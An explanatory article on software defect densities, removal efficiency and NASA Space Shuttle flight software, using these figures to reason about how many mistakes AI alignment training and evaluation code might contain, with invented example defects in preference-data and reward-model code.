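# Defect rates in safety-critical software and what they imply for AI alignment code

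## How software defects are counted, and what alignment code is

A software defect is a mistake in a program that can make it behave in a way its makers did not intend. Engineers have counted defects since the early decades of the software industry, usually per thousand lines of code. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software Metrics and Risk*, trace the first attempt to predict that number to a 1971 paper by Akiyama. At about the same time, IBM began to measure the share of defects its programmers removed before release, according to the consultant Capers Jones (2012) in *Software Quality Metrics*. Such counts matter most for safety-critical software, such as the software that flies spacecraft and airliners, because one failure can kill people.

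Alignment code is safety software written by the companies that build the most capable AI models. It trains a model towards the behaviour its developers intend or tests whether the model has that behaviour, and it includes the associated configuration and data pipelines. No company appears to have published a defect density for alignment code, so any estimate of how many mistakes it contains has to be based on other software. The older figures for that software have to be compared carefully because they are not all counts of the same thing.

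### Error, defect and failure

Suppose that people rate two answers from an AI model on a scale of 1 to 5, and that a programmer writes a short function to record which answer they preferred:

```python
def preferred(rating_a, rating_b):
    # Return the answer with the higher rating.
    # Return None if the ratings are equal, so the pair is left out.
    if rating_a >= rating_b:
        return "A"
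    return "B"
```

The programmer forgot about ties while writing the comparison `rating_a >= rating_b`. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for a widely used testing qualification, calls a human mistake like this an error. The defect is the resulting flaw in the code, a missing branch for equal ratings. A failure happens when the function receives 4 and 4 and returns "A". The function still returns the right answer for unequal ratings, such as 5 and 2, so the defect never causes a failure if no rater gives equal ratings.

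Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a defect active when an input triggers it and it puts the program into a wrong state, and dormant otherwise. A typical defect alternates between the two. They say most defects that survive in large, complex software are hard to reproduce because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A tie between two ratings is a mild case. A failure that occurs only when a machine is overloaded and two messages arrive in an unusual order is closer to what they mean.

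The vocabulary varies between sources. Avižienis and colleagues use "error" for a wrong internal state, such as the "A" stored for a tied pair but not yet used. The *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* (IEEE, 2010) reserves "fault" for a defect that someone meets while the program is running, so a defect that a reviewer catches by reading the code never becomes a fault. IEEE has listed the standard as inactive since March 2020, though its categories remain useful. ISTQB treats "defect", "fault" and "bug" as synonyms, which is usually precise enough for counting.

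The defect in `preferred` is also a silent defect, meaning one that raises no error and leaves the measurements people watch looking normal. On a tie, the program simply files the pair under "A". A tester can still catch the mistake easily, because the comment makes clear that 4 and 4 should give `None`. Testers call such independent knowledge of the correct output a test oracle. Without one, a tester can see a wrong output and not recognise that it is wrong.

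### Density, residual defects and removal efficiency

Defect density is the number of defects divided by the size of the program. The usual unit of size is the KLOC, a thousand lines of source code. Malaiya (2025), in *Software Reliability*, a set of university lecture slides, leaves comment lines out of the count, and many counting rules leave out blank lines too. A residual defect is one that is still in the code after review and testing, whether or not anyone knows about it. Removal efficiency is the share of all defects introduced that the developers remove before release. The three fit together in one line:

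residual defects = KLOC × defects introduced per KLOC × (1 − removal efficiency)

A 100 KLOC program whose programmers introduce 30 defects per KLOC starts with 3,000 defects. If review and testing remove 95% of them, 150 remain, which is a residual density of 1.5 per KLOC. Removing 90% would leave 300, and removing 99% would leave 30.

High removal efficiency normally comes from using several weak checks in sequence. In Jones's illustration, 1,000 defects go through seven kinds of testing, none of which catches more than 35% of the defects that reach it. Together the tests remove 86.6% of the defects and miss 134. When he adds automated code analysis and formal inspection before the same seven tests, and assumes that each test then works somewhat better, only 5 defects remain. These numbers are his assumptions, not measurements, but in any sequence of checks, the share of defects that escapes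 them all is the product of the shares that escape each one.

The worked example also leaves out the defects that repairs introduce. *Facing the Facts* (O'Beirne, 2008), a paper on spreadsheet quality, includes a case in which 3% of changes contain a new mistake. At that rate, the 2,850 repairs above would add about 85 defects, some of which later tests would catch.

Nobody can measure removal efficiency directly, because nobody knows how many defects the software originally had. Companies instead estimate it from the defects they have found. In Jones's procedure, a team that finds 95 defects before release and hears of 5 more from users in the next 90 days has a removal efficiency of 95%. Defects that no user has found by day 90 are not counted, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and it could be much too high for software that few people use.

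Two more quantities matter when a single failure could be very serious. The critical fraction is the share of residual defects that could cause the worst kind of failure. If it were 1% in the example, one or two of the 150 defects would be of that kind. Churn is the number of lines programmers add or change per unit of time. New lines bring new defects, however thoroughly the team has fixed the old ones.

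### Why published densities are hard to compare

Alenezi and Abunadi (2015), in *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective*, computed defect densities from 0.06 to 11.30 per KLOC for eight open-source programs. This range could reflect how well people wrote the programs, but also how many people used them and reported problems. Densities from different studies also differ for other reasons unrelated to quality.

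Defect density depends heavily on when the defects are counted. Malaiya collects typical multipliers from the literature for projects developed in fixed phases. If the density at the start of system testing is 1, it is about 4 at the start of unit testing (the testing of individual pieces) and about 0.35 when the software goes into use. The density of the same code can therefore differ more than elevenfold between unit testing and use. Malaiya offers the multipliers as an indication of spread, not as constants.

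A high defect count in testing does not necessarily mean a high count after release. In Fenton and Neil's data from a very large system, modules with many faults before release tended to show very few afterwards, and the modules with the most faults in use were ones where testers had found none. They attribute the low counts in the first group to thorough testing. They add that a module that never runs in operation will show no faults, however many it contains.

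Defect rates also depend on which severity levels are counted. IEEE suggests five levels, from "blocking" down to "inconsequential", and leaves the grading to the organisation responsible for the software. In one of Jones's modelled projects, 50,000 lines of Java reach customers with 115 defects, 22 of them high-severity. The rate is 2.3 defects per KLOC if all defects are counted, or 0.44 if only high-severity ones are. Rates also depend on which sources of defects are included. IEEE's categories include mistakes in requirements, design, configuration and user documentation as well as in coding, while many published counts cover the code alone.

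The denominator can move as well. Suppose that a team changes 10,000 lines in a product of 100,000 and that users then report 20 defects. Divided by the whole product, that is 0.2 per KLOC; divided by the changed lines, it is 2. Alenezi and Abunadi found both approaches in earlier research, along with a third that adds up the defects of every release and divides by the size of the last one. Reused code also pulls the figure down, because it has usually had more testing already. Malaiya's correction for this is

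reuse factor = u × (d_r / d_n) + (1 − u)

where u is the reused share of the program, and d_r and d_n are the densities of reused and new code. If half of a program is reused and that half has a fifth of the density of new code, the factor is 0.6. The published density falls by 40% although the programmers made just as many mistakes per new line as before.

Any count of defects made after release depends on how long reports are collected and how many people use the software. Jones complains that the International Software Benchmark Standards Group, which collects data from many companies, stops counting after 30 days, when only about a fifth of the 90-day reports have come in. The team that found 95 defects before release would then count 1 afterward instead of 5, and its removal efficiency would be 99% instead of 95%. O'Beirne retells a story from Hewlett-Packard about a system that nobody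 was using, whose lack of reported defects was at first mistaken for high quality. The number of users matters for alignment code because much of it is used only inside one company.

### The objection to counting lines

Defect density also depends on the programming language. Jones considers lines of code the wrong denominator and calls their use in economic studies "professional malpractice". He gives the example of one application written in both C and Java, and assumes that the C version needs twice as many lines.

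| | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects from requirements, design, documents and bad fixes | 35 | 35 |
| Defects in the source code | 30 | 15 |
| All defects | 65 | 50 |
| All defects per KLOC | 32.5 | 50 |
| All defects per function point | 3.25 | 2.5 |

The Java version has fewer defects in total but more per KLOC, because requirements and design cause the same number of mistakes in either language and the Java version has fewer lines. Jones prefers function points, a measure developed at IBM in the 1970s that sizes a program by what it does for its users instead of by the length of its code. The Java version has fewer defects per function point, so this measure ranks the two versions correctly.

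The usual reply is that a script can count lines in any repository in seconds, and that most of the historical record is in KLOC. Jones concedes that counting function points by hand is slow and has cost more than $5 per point, which held back their use, though he expected automated methods to fix this. He also lists more than a dozen competing variants of the measure, so function points need a counting rule as much as lines do. Fenton and Neil found that more elaborate measures of program complexity correlate very closely with lines of code and predict faults hardly any better.

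The table suggests a further answer to the objection. Both versions have 15 source-code defects per KLOC. Jones counts this as a distortion too, because it hides the fact that the C program has twice as many. But multiplying 15 by the size of each program, 2 or 1 KLOC, gives the right total, so the objection has much less force against predicting the number of coding mistakes in a known quantity of code than against ranking languages or teams. Such a prediction does require density to be roughly equal across languages, which Jones's example assumes. Alenezi and Abunadi cite a comparison by Phipps in which C++ programs had two to three times as many defects per line as Java programs, so an estimate that applies one language's density to another could be off by about that much.

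### What alignment code consists of

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Alignment training then shapes how the model responds to people. The details differ between companies, but the software for alignment training generally has the parts described below. The example defects for each part are invented, and a later section covers real ones.

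The process starts with data. Demonstrations are good example answers, often written by people, that the model learns to imitate. Preference data consists of pairs of answers, each labeled with the one that a person or another model judged better. The function `preferred` could be part of the code that prepares preference data, and its defect would cause the model to learn to slightly favor whichever answer came first.

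People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements. It gives each answer a score r. A common method treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. A defect could make the code read the score from the padding added after a short answer instead of from the end of the answer.

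Automated graders also produce scores. Some are ordinary programs that run code against tests or compare a number with a known solution, and others are language models that follow written marking instructions. If a script reads only the first digit of a grade out of ten, it records every 10 as a 1.

In the reinforcement-learning loop, the model generates answers, the reward model or a grader scores them, and the loop adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and developers often subtract from it a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because training without one tends to produce strange answers that score well. A defect in the loop could measure that drift against the model's most recent copy instead of the original, which would keep the penalty near zero however heavily the developers weighted it.

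All of this runs on many chips at once. Distributed-training libraries split the work among the chips and combine the results at every step, and a mistake in how they distribute random numbers could leave whole groups of chips training on identical examples. Configuration files set the learning rate, data, reward model and other options for a particular run. One outdated file path could make a run train against last month's reward model. IEEE's list of sample defects has a close equivalent from ordinary software, a build that includes the wrong source file.

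Evaluations are tests that developers run on a model during and after training, for instance to see whether it refuses to help with a weapon or admits what it does not know. An evaluation script that treats an empty reply as a refusal would give a perfect safety score to a model that had stopped producing output.

ISTQB counts mistakes in test scripts and build files as defects, just as it counts mistakes in source code, and there is good reason to do the same here. Defect density is then an awkward measure, because a configuration file may be forty lines long and a data set has no lines of code, yet a mistake in either can affect the whole run. Nearly all of the invented defects above are also silent, and oracles are scarce. It is easy to work out what `preferred` should return for 4 and 4, but nobody can work out in advance exactly what a correctly trained model would output. A model that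 is slightly off because of a defect therefore looks much like one that is slightly off for another reason.

A model can also go wrong when the code has no mistake in it. Avižienis and colleagues write that a system can fail because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. ISTQB similarly distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks it against what people need. The function that mishandles ties has an implementation defect, because its behaviour contradicts its comment. If the raters were told to pick the more convincing answer when the developers wanted the more accurate one, flawless code would implement a wrong specification. Even if the specification were right, training a model on human approval might not make it behave well when no human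 can check its work, in which case the theory behind the method is wrong. Defect densities mainly measure implementation defects. Counts that include requirements defects, as Jones's do, also cover some wrong specifications, but none of these counts would include a wrong theory.

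## Ordinary software: how many defects go in and how many are removed

Most published defect counts come from commercial and open-source software, written without the special rules that apply to spacecraft and airliners. Programmers on such projects seem to introduce between 20 and 100 defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). Review and testing remove most of them, leaving from less than 0.1 to about 25 per KLOC in the software that reaches users.

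### Densities before and after release

The sources for these numbers vary in quality. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, describe ordinary practice mainly to contrast it with a stricter method they advocate. Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* (2004) is a handbook for programmers. Bugayenko's *Defects Density* is a set of lecture slides that quotes both works. *Latent Defects* (2012) is an article for engineers who write embedded software, which runs inside devices such as infusion pumps. Its numbers come from Jones, who supplied some privately. Hopkins and Hatton (2019), in *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system*, counted the recorded defects in a library of mathematical routines from the Numerical Algorithms Group (NAG).

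| Source | Sample | Counting rule | Before release, per KLOC | After release, per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb and Mills, quoted by Bugayenko | Normal development, no sample given | Fixes | 20–60 | – |
| Cobb and Mills | One commercial product of 80 KLOC, built with their method | Failures | 3.4 in final testing | 0.1 |
| McConnell, quoted by Bugayenko | Industry average, no sample given | Errors in delivered software | – | 1–25 |
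| McConnell, quoted by Bugayenko | Microsoft | Defects | 10–20 in testing | 0.5 |
| *Latent Defects* | Embedded software | Bugs, converted to lines of C | About 50 introduced (inferred) | 2.5 |
| Hopkins and Hatton | NAG Fortran library | Recorded defects over about 30 years, per thousand executable lines | – | 4.9 |
| Alenezi and Abunadi | Eight open-source programs | Reported defects | – | 0.06–11.30 |

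Hopkins and Hatton offer their data and analysis scripts for download, so anyone can check the NAG row. The open-source row is also based on public code. The embedded row depends on one consultant's data, part of which is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the count. The other rows are statements of professional experience, except the one for the 80 KLOC product, which Cobb and Mills chose for a "selected sample" of successful projects.

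In the embedded row, teams remove about 95% of their defects and deliver 2.5 per KLOC, so they must start with about 50 per KLOC. *Latent Defects* also cites other data putting the starting number at 50 to 100. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, Jones gives an American average of 5.00 defects per function point in 2012, counting mistakes in requirements, design, code, documents and repairs. At 100 lines per function point, as in his earlier C example, that is also 50 per KLOC. Both estimates come from Jones, though, so their agreement is weak support for either. If coding mistakes made up 30 of every 65 defects, as in the C example, there would be about 23 of them per KLOC, near the bottom of Cobb and Mills's range.

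Jones puts the best projects below 2.00 defects per function point and says projects in litigation over poor quality can exceed 7.00. The second figure is about three and a half times the first, whereas the highest after-release density in the table is about 400 times the lowest. Different counting rules must explain part of that gap, but differences in how many defects were removed probably explain much of it too. In *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018) studied 35 software projects and found that programmers in the same organisation introduced defects at a fairly steady rate, while the share that each check removed varied widely from project to project.

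The after-release figures probably understate residual defects. McConnell notes that projects with defect rates ten times his range "tend not to be reported", and suspects that nobody finishes them. According to The Shape of Code's *fault density so costly to calculate that few values are reliable* (2017), users never report most of the faults they meet, and a fair comparison between two programs would require knowing how many different kinds of input each had processed. In Jones's data, about 12% of the delivered defects in a 100 KLOC product are found in the first year if it has one user, and about 90% if it has ten million, so the same code would appear to have more than seven times as many defects with the larger number of users.

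Jawish, Evrard and colleagues (2026) warn in *Algorithm-driven Development* that defect densities depend on how each project defines a defect and when it counts defects. They cite a survey by Shah and colleagues (2012), which found an average of 7.47 defects per KLOC across 109 projects and 5.9 for Java projects. In an extreme example of how the definition affects the result, Bugayenko's slides report between 40 and 227 GitHub issues per KLOC for six of his own open-source repositories. These are not defect densities, because people also use GitHub issues for feature requests and questions.

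It is also unclear how much a formal development process helps. *Latent Defects* uses Jones's data to relate defects to the Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which grades an organisation's process from level 1 (ad hoc) to level 5. A million-line project at level 1 would reach customers with about 10,000 bugs, or 10 per KLOC. Shah (2014), in *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality*, also analysed data from Jones's company. He found a difference in defect density between level 1 and level 3, but none between CMMI projects and others, possibly because many of the others had good processes of their own.

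### Removal as a series of filters

If programmers introduce D₀ defects per KLOC, and n stages of review and testing remove the shares e₁ to eₙ of the defects that reach them, the density left at the end is

Dₙ = D₀ × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

If code starts with 50 defects per KLOC and goes through four stages that each remove 60% of the remaining defects, the density falls to 20, 8, 3.2 and finally 1.28, a total reduction of about 97%. The first stage removes 30 defects per KLOC and the fourth fewer than 2, even if both cost the same. A manager who looked only at the number of defects found might cancel the fourth stage as wasteful, but the released software would then contain two and a half times as many defects.

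The formula is exact if each e describes the defects that reach that stage. It is too optimistic if e was measured on fresh code and is assumed to hold for code that has already been through other checks. Suppose that half of the 50 defects are easy and any stage catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and any stage catches 30%. A stage applied to fresh code still removes 60% on average.

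| Defects per KLOC left after | All defects equally hard to find | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Stage 2 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Stage 3 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| Stage 4 | 1.28 | 6.0 |

The first two stages find nearly all the easy defects, so the defects left for the later stages are almost all hard to find, and those stages remove only about 30% of them. The program ends up with 6.0 defects per KLOC, almost five times the prediction.

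Real checks tend to miss the same defects. A programmer who forgets about ties while writing `preferred` will probably forget them again while writing its tests. A reviewer and a tester who work from the same incomplete requirements will both overlook the missing case, and a failure that needs two messages to arrive in an unusual order is hard to notice when reading the code and hard to trigger in a test. Nichols and colleagues assume in their calculations that every stage removes all kinds of defects about equally well, which they acknowledge is a simplification. But if a second check is strong where the first is weak, it will remove a larger share of the remaining defects than it would have removed from fresh code. This is a good reason to use different kinds of checks instead of repeating one.

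Averaging over many teams causes a further error. In one organisation that Nichols and colleagues studied, projects whose programmers caught many defects by rereading their own code also caught many when colleagues inspected it. The first figure accounted for about 78% of the variation in the second. The researchers suggest that both tasks use similar skills. If, for example, half of all teams remove 80% of defects at each of two stages and the other half remove 40%, the average efficiency is 60% at both stages, so the formula predicts that 16% of defects remain. But 4% would remain at the good teams and 36% at the bad ones, an average of 20%, and customers of the bad teams would receive nine times as many defects as those of the good ones.

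Repairs add defects too. Cobb and Mills describe a study by Ed Adams, who traced every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years. Most of the failures were caused by earlier attempts to fix other failures. *Zero Defect Software*, which argues for developing software without unit testing, says that 15% or more of unit-test fixes lead to deeper failures. If a share b of repairs introduces a new defect, a stage with efficiency e multiplies the defect density by 1 − e(1 − b) instead of 1 − e. With four stages of 60%, the 3% from the earlier spreadsheet case would raise the final density from 1.28 to 1.53, and 15% would raise it to 2.88. This assumes that the new defects are no harder to find than the old ones. Cobb and Mills think they are harder to find, because a programmer who patches one module until it works may break the way it fits with the others.

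### What review, testing and static analysis remove

The study by Nichols and colleagues is one of the few to measure how efficiently individual stages remove defects. The researchers work at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They studied 35 projects from three organisations, which make avionics, business-intelligence and design-automation software. All the projects used the Team Software Process, in which engineers log each defect as they find it, along with the stages that introduced and removed it and the minutes spent repairing it. The researchers used these logs to calculate each stage's yield, which is the percentage of the defects present that the stage removed.

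Programmers reread their own code in a personal review, and their colleagues read it in a code inspection. A unit test runs one piece of the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A static analysis tool examines the code without running it and reports places that match a fixed set of suspicious patterns, such as using a variable before giving it a value.

| Yield | Avionics (5 projects) | Business intelligence (16 projects) | Design automation (14 projects) |
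|---|---|---|---|
| Personal review | Tool only | 25% | 25% |
| Code inspection | 68% | 65% | 32% |
| Unit test | 51% | 55% | 65% |
| Static analysis | 12% | 11% | About 37% |

Inspection and unit testing removed far more defects than static analysis in the first two organisations. The avionics engineers ran their static analysis tool during personal review, which removed 2,256 defects, about a quarter as many as inspection. Nichols and colleagues believe that the tool found nearly all of these, rather than the engineers' rereading. The figure for business intelligence is an estimate, because the engineers there used two tools at several stages and did not record all of the findings separately.

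In their discussion, Nichols and colleagues give a static-analysis yield of 63% for the design automation organisation, but they also write that the tool reduced the density from 1.9 to 1.2 defects per KLOC, a reduction of 37%. Their model of the same organisation uses 37.5%, so the 63% looks like the share of defects that survived the tool. Even 37% is much higher than in the other organisations. The researchers suggest that the later stages may have missed defects, which would inflate the figure, or that the tool may have found defects that other techniques tend to miss. The tool also ran just before the final tests and found only 74 defects.

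The projects behind these averages varied widely. Across the 14 design-automation projects, unit testing removed between 0% and 99% of the defects present, and inspection removed between 1% and 76%. A team that plans with these averages could badly overestimate or underestimate how many defects its own testing and inspection will remove.

eWeek quotes Jones as saying that formal inspections of designs and code remove about 65% of defects on average, which is very close to the result in two of the study's three organisations. But he puts most forms of testing below 30%, well under the study's 51% to 65% for unit tests. The projects in the study may have tested unusually well, since the Team Software Process strongly emphasises quality and the researchers warn that this could bias their results. Cobb and Mills's numbers are closer to the study's. They write that ordinary unit testing leaves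 10 to 30 fixes per KLOC for later stages, half of the 20 to 60 they consider typical. If both ranges describe the same kind of code, unit testing removes about half of the defects.

The avionics yields can go straight into the filter formula, because each describes the defects that reached its stage. On average, the tool-driven review removed 14% of them, compiling 7%, inspection 68%, unit testing 51% and integration testing, which checks whether the pieces work together, 40%. The share of coding defects left is then

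0.86 × 0.93 × 0.32 × 0.49 × 0.60 = 0.075

or 7.5%. Starting from 50 defects per KLOC, that would leave about 3.8 before the final system test. Without the tool the share would be 8.7%, or about 4.4 per KLOC. Leaving out inspection instead would raise the density to nearly 12, provided that the other yields stayed the same.

Nichols and colleagues estimated the benefit of the tools in much the same way. They had planned to compare projects from before and after a company adopted its tools, but the projects varied too much for any effect to be visible. They therefore took the measured yields, set the tool's yield to zero, and used a model to calculate how many defects would escape. They concluded that the tools improved quality in every organisation, but this result follows partly from the model, in which removing any useful stage must increase the number of escapes. The conclusion would not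 hold if engineers who had a tool read their code less carefully. Nichols and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and point out that the avionics tool removed fewer defects than they would expect from a good personal review. In the business-intelligence projects, by contrast, the median review yield was 22% both overall and in the projects where the tools found the most.

Engineers at the business-intelligence organisation logged 4,002 defects that they had introduced while coding. They removed 3,725 of these, or 93%, before testing, through personal review, static analysis and inspection. Unit testing removed another 230, and only 3 were found after all the tests were over. That would be a removal efficiency of 99.9%, which is hard to believe. The figure is only an upper limit, because the logs come from the development teams and Nichols and colleagues did not measure defects in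 the field.

Removing defects early also took less time. A coding defect in these projects took about 5 minutes to find and fix during inspection, 11 minutes in unit testing and 36 in system testing. Reviewers see the faulty line itself, while testers have to trace a wrong result back to its cause. The time saved by early removal may be smaller than it looks if the defects that survive until system testing are also harder to fix.

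Cobb and Mills go further and would replace unit testing. In their method, called Cleanroom engineering, programmers write down what each part of a program should do and argue step by step that the code does exactly that. The programmers never run the code themselves, and a separate group tests it with inputs chosen at random in proportion to how often users are likely to enter them. According to Cobb and Mills, the arguments leave only 2 to 5 fixes per KLOC for later stages, compared with 10 to 30 after ordinary unit testing. One of their examples is the 63 KLOC of software for an IBM typewriter, which had been in use for more than six years with millions of users and no reported failure. The result is impressive, though typewriter software can be specified much more completely than most software. Cobb and Mills also worked for a company called Software Engineering Technology and chose the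 examples themselves, and their comparison leaves out ordinary projects that happened to go well.

### Where the remaining defects are

A density of 5 defects per KLOC might suggest one defect in every 200 lines, but defects are much less evenly spread than that. The best evidence here comes from the NAG library. Its maintainers recorded the defect history of each routine in the routine's own file, and the mathematics states precisely what each one should compute, so there is little doubt about what counts as a defect. Hopkins and Hatton give the distribution for 2,181 routines:

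| Defects found in a routine | Routines | Share of routines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,749 | 80.2% |
| 1 | 322 | 14.8% |
| 2 | 65 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 24 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 5 to 10 | 11 | 0.5% |

Four in five routines had no known defect after three decades of heavy use. If the 645 defects had been distributed among the routines at random, about 74% of the routines would still have had none. The routines with several defects are stronger evidence of clustering. Eleven routines had five or more defects, whereas a random distribution would have produced almost no such routines, and the 110 routines with at least two defects contained half of the total. Some of this clustering is due to length, since longer routines have more room for mistakes, but these 110 routines held only about 9% of the executable lines.

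Hopkins and Hatton tested whether they could predict which routines have the most defects from 17 properties that programmers commonly associate with bad code. These included the number of lines, the number of decisions and the number of "goto" statements, which make a program jump from one place to another. The best single predictor, the number of variables and other declared items in use, explained about a quarter of the variation in defects. The number of executable lines explained a fifth. Hopkins and Hatton suspect that the defects cluster largely by chance.

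Known defects are a better guide to where others will be found. A routine had a 20% chance of containing at least one known defect. Given one defect, the chance of a second was 25%; given two, the chance of a third was 41%; and given three, the chance of a fourth was 47%. A team that has just fixed a defect should therefore look for another in the same routine before moving on. These percentages could be slightly inflated if the maintainers already did that, because they would have searched the routines with known defects more thoroughly.

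Other studies that Bugayenko quotes link defects to the history and size of the code. Nagappan and Ball used measures of relative churn, roughly how much of a component's code had recently changed, to distinguish fault-prone components of Windows Server 2003 from the rest with 89% accuracy. Basili and Perricone found that larger modules had fewer errors for their size than smaller ones. Koru and colleagues reported a similar pattern in four large programs, including Mozilla. Bigger classes (units of code) had more defects in total but fewer per line. If this holds generally, multiplying a single defect density by the length of each file will underestimate the defects in small files and overestimate those in large ones. The estimate for a whole program will be less affected if its mix of file sizes resembles that of the code used to calculate the density.

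### Security vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. Vulnerabilities get much more publicity than other defects, and a count of them is easily mistaken for a count of all defects. Nichols and colleagues cite Shin and Williams's study of a web browser, in which 21.1% of the files contained faults and 13% of the faults were vulnerabilities. A browser constantly handles pages written by strangers, so vulnerabilities probably make up a larger share of its faults than they do in software that only trusted colleagues use.

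A study by Heffley and Meunier, which Nichols and colleagues cite, attributed 64% of the entries in the US National Vulnerability Database to programming errors. Nichols and colleagues therefore assume that practices that remove defects in general also remove vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they recorded neither the severity of the defects nor their relevance to security. A static analysis tool with a good set of security patterns might remove a much larger share of vulnerabilities than of other defects.

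Vulnerabilities differ from other defects mainly in how people find them. In Adams's data on IBM products, a third of the defects each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Such a defect can survive decades of ordinary testing and do almost no harm, but an attacker can work out which rare input triggers it and supply that input on purpose. The number of vulnerabilities found in a program therefore depends heavily on how hard people have looked, and a sudden rise may reflect better searching rather than worse code.

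A low count of vulnerabilities doesn't mean there are few other defects either. A security reviewer could reasonably pass the mistake in `preferred`, because it corrupts training data but gives an attacker no access.

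## NASA flight software: the Space Shuttle and robotic missions

The Space Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011, and its crews depended on software almost constantly from launch to landing. The programmers who maintained this software released far fewer new defects per KLOC than ordinary projects do. They also kept detailed records of the defects they found, including how long each had been in the program and what it could have done. A columnist in Communications of the ACM complains that people have called the Shuttle code "perfect software" with "zero defects". Both descriptions are false, though the columnist also considers the software a remarkable achievement.

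### The program and its cost

The Shuttle's main program, the Primary Avionics Software System, throttled the engines, fired the steering jets and guided the landing. IBM developed it for NASA. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), it had about 420,000 lines of code. Another 1.4 million lines of support software built and tested it, simulated flights and tracked versions. About 275 people worked on the project. The council writes that the support software had to be as good as the flight software, because a faulty tool can hide a defect or introduce one. A NASA abstract, *Space Shuttle Software Development and Certification*, also lists trusted tools among the basic requirements for reliable software.

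In critical phases of flight, up to four computers ran identical copies of the program and compared their results every 3 to 4 milliseconds. This protected the crew against a computer failure but not against a defect in the program, because every copy would contain it. A different company, Rockwell, therefore wrote a smaller backup program that could complete a launch or a landing. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes the two programs as essentially independent. By 1996 no crew had needed the backup in flight.

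NASA spent about $100 million a year on developing and checking the Shuttle's software, according to the National Research Council. This figure seems to include the backup program and the software that controlled the main engines, so it is too high for the main program alone. *The Software Product Assurance Metrics Study* (Bush, 1989) cites an unpublished report that is a better guide. That report puts the cost of the Shuttle's flight code at about $500 per line, half of it for maintenance.

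The program changed slowly. *Space Shuttle GPCF* (Ogletree, 2001) describes the work at United Space Alliance, the contractor that later took over the software. A new release came out about once a year, but each took 36 months to prepare, so several were always in progress. Developers and NASA spent 9 months agreeing on requirements, 10 months writing the code, 8 months testing it and 9 months adapting it to particular missions. A typical release changed only 2–3% of the lines, or roughly 8,400 to 12,600. If 275 people were still working on the project, they changed fewer than 50 lines of flight code per person per year, although they also maintained the support software.

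### Few new defects, many old ones

Ogletree writes that the program had averaged fewer than 0.1 product defects per thousand modified lines over the previous five years. That is less than a tenth of the lowest density in McConnell's industry range. At this rate, a release that changed 10,000 lines would add fewer than one defect on average.

James Orr, who tested the software before the first flight, later published counts that look much worse. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports 2,764 confirmed errors in the 16 major releases before that flight. In January 1986, the software still contained more than 300 errors that engineers found over the next 25 years. In 420,000 lines, that is at least 0.7 errors per KLOC, about seven times the rate Ogletree gives for new changes.

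Ogletree's rate covers only the lines modified in each release, while Orr's count covers the whole program, much of which IBM had written before the first flight under a weaker process. Bush cites IBM figures of 2.25 defects per KLOC reaching NASA in 1982, 0.97 in 1983 and 0.08 in 1984 (her text gives 1985 for the last one). Over the same period, the share of all defects that IBM found before the code came under configuration control, after which any change needs formal approval, rose from 50% to 90%. This would reduce the defects that get past that point by a factor of five, but the density of defects reaching NASA fell by a factor of 28. Either the later tests also improved a great deal and programmers made fewer mistakes, or the most recent figure was incomplete.

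The defect count was probably somewhat incomplete, because old defects came to light very slowly. If engineers found 300 of them over 25 years, the average was 12 a year, or about 4% of the original number. The pace must have varied, since NASA searched especially hard after the Challenger accident. But a team that stopped counting a year or two after a release would have missed most of the defects of this kind.

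| Shuttle software | What the figure counts | Defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight in 1981 | Confirmed errors in 16 major releases, divided by the program's later size | About 6.6 |
| 1982 | Defects that reached NASA | 2.25 |
| 1983 | Defects that reached NASA | 0.97 |
| 1984 | Defects that reached NASA | 0.08 |
| January 1986 | Defects in the whole program that engineers found by 2011 | At least 0.7 |
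| About 1996–2001 | Product defects per thousand modified lines | Below 0.1 |

The densities in the first and fifth rows are Orr's counts divided by 420,000 lines, the size of the program in the mid-1990s. The program was probably smaller in the 1980s, so the true densities would have been somewhat higher.

Very few of these defects caused failures in flight. The National Research Council counted 12 in-flight errors between 1981 and early 1993, of which three threatened a mission and none threatened the crew. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* (2012) quotes a later account of only three in-flight software errors in 12 years. The program had hundreds of residual defects, but most could cause an error only in circumstances that never arose, and many were in code for emergencies that no crew ever faced.

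### Defects that could have killed the crew

Shuttle engineers graded each defect from severity 1, which could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, to severity 5, which covered trivial matters such as breaches of programming standards. They based the grade only on the worst possible result, however unlikely. A 1986 analysis of the errors reported since the first flight found that about 2% of those in the ascent and entry software could have killed the crew.

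Orr applies this fraction to the 2,764 errors from before the first flight and estimates that about 55 were of this kind. That number is an extrapolation, because nobody recorded severity at the time. Some of the errors were outside the ascent and entry software, though Orr suspects that more than 1 in 50 errors in the early releases were critical.

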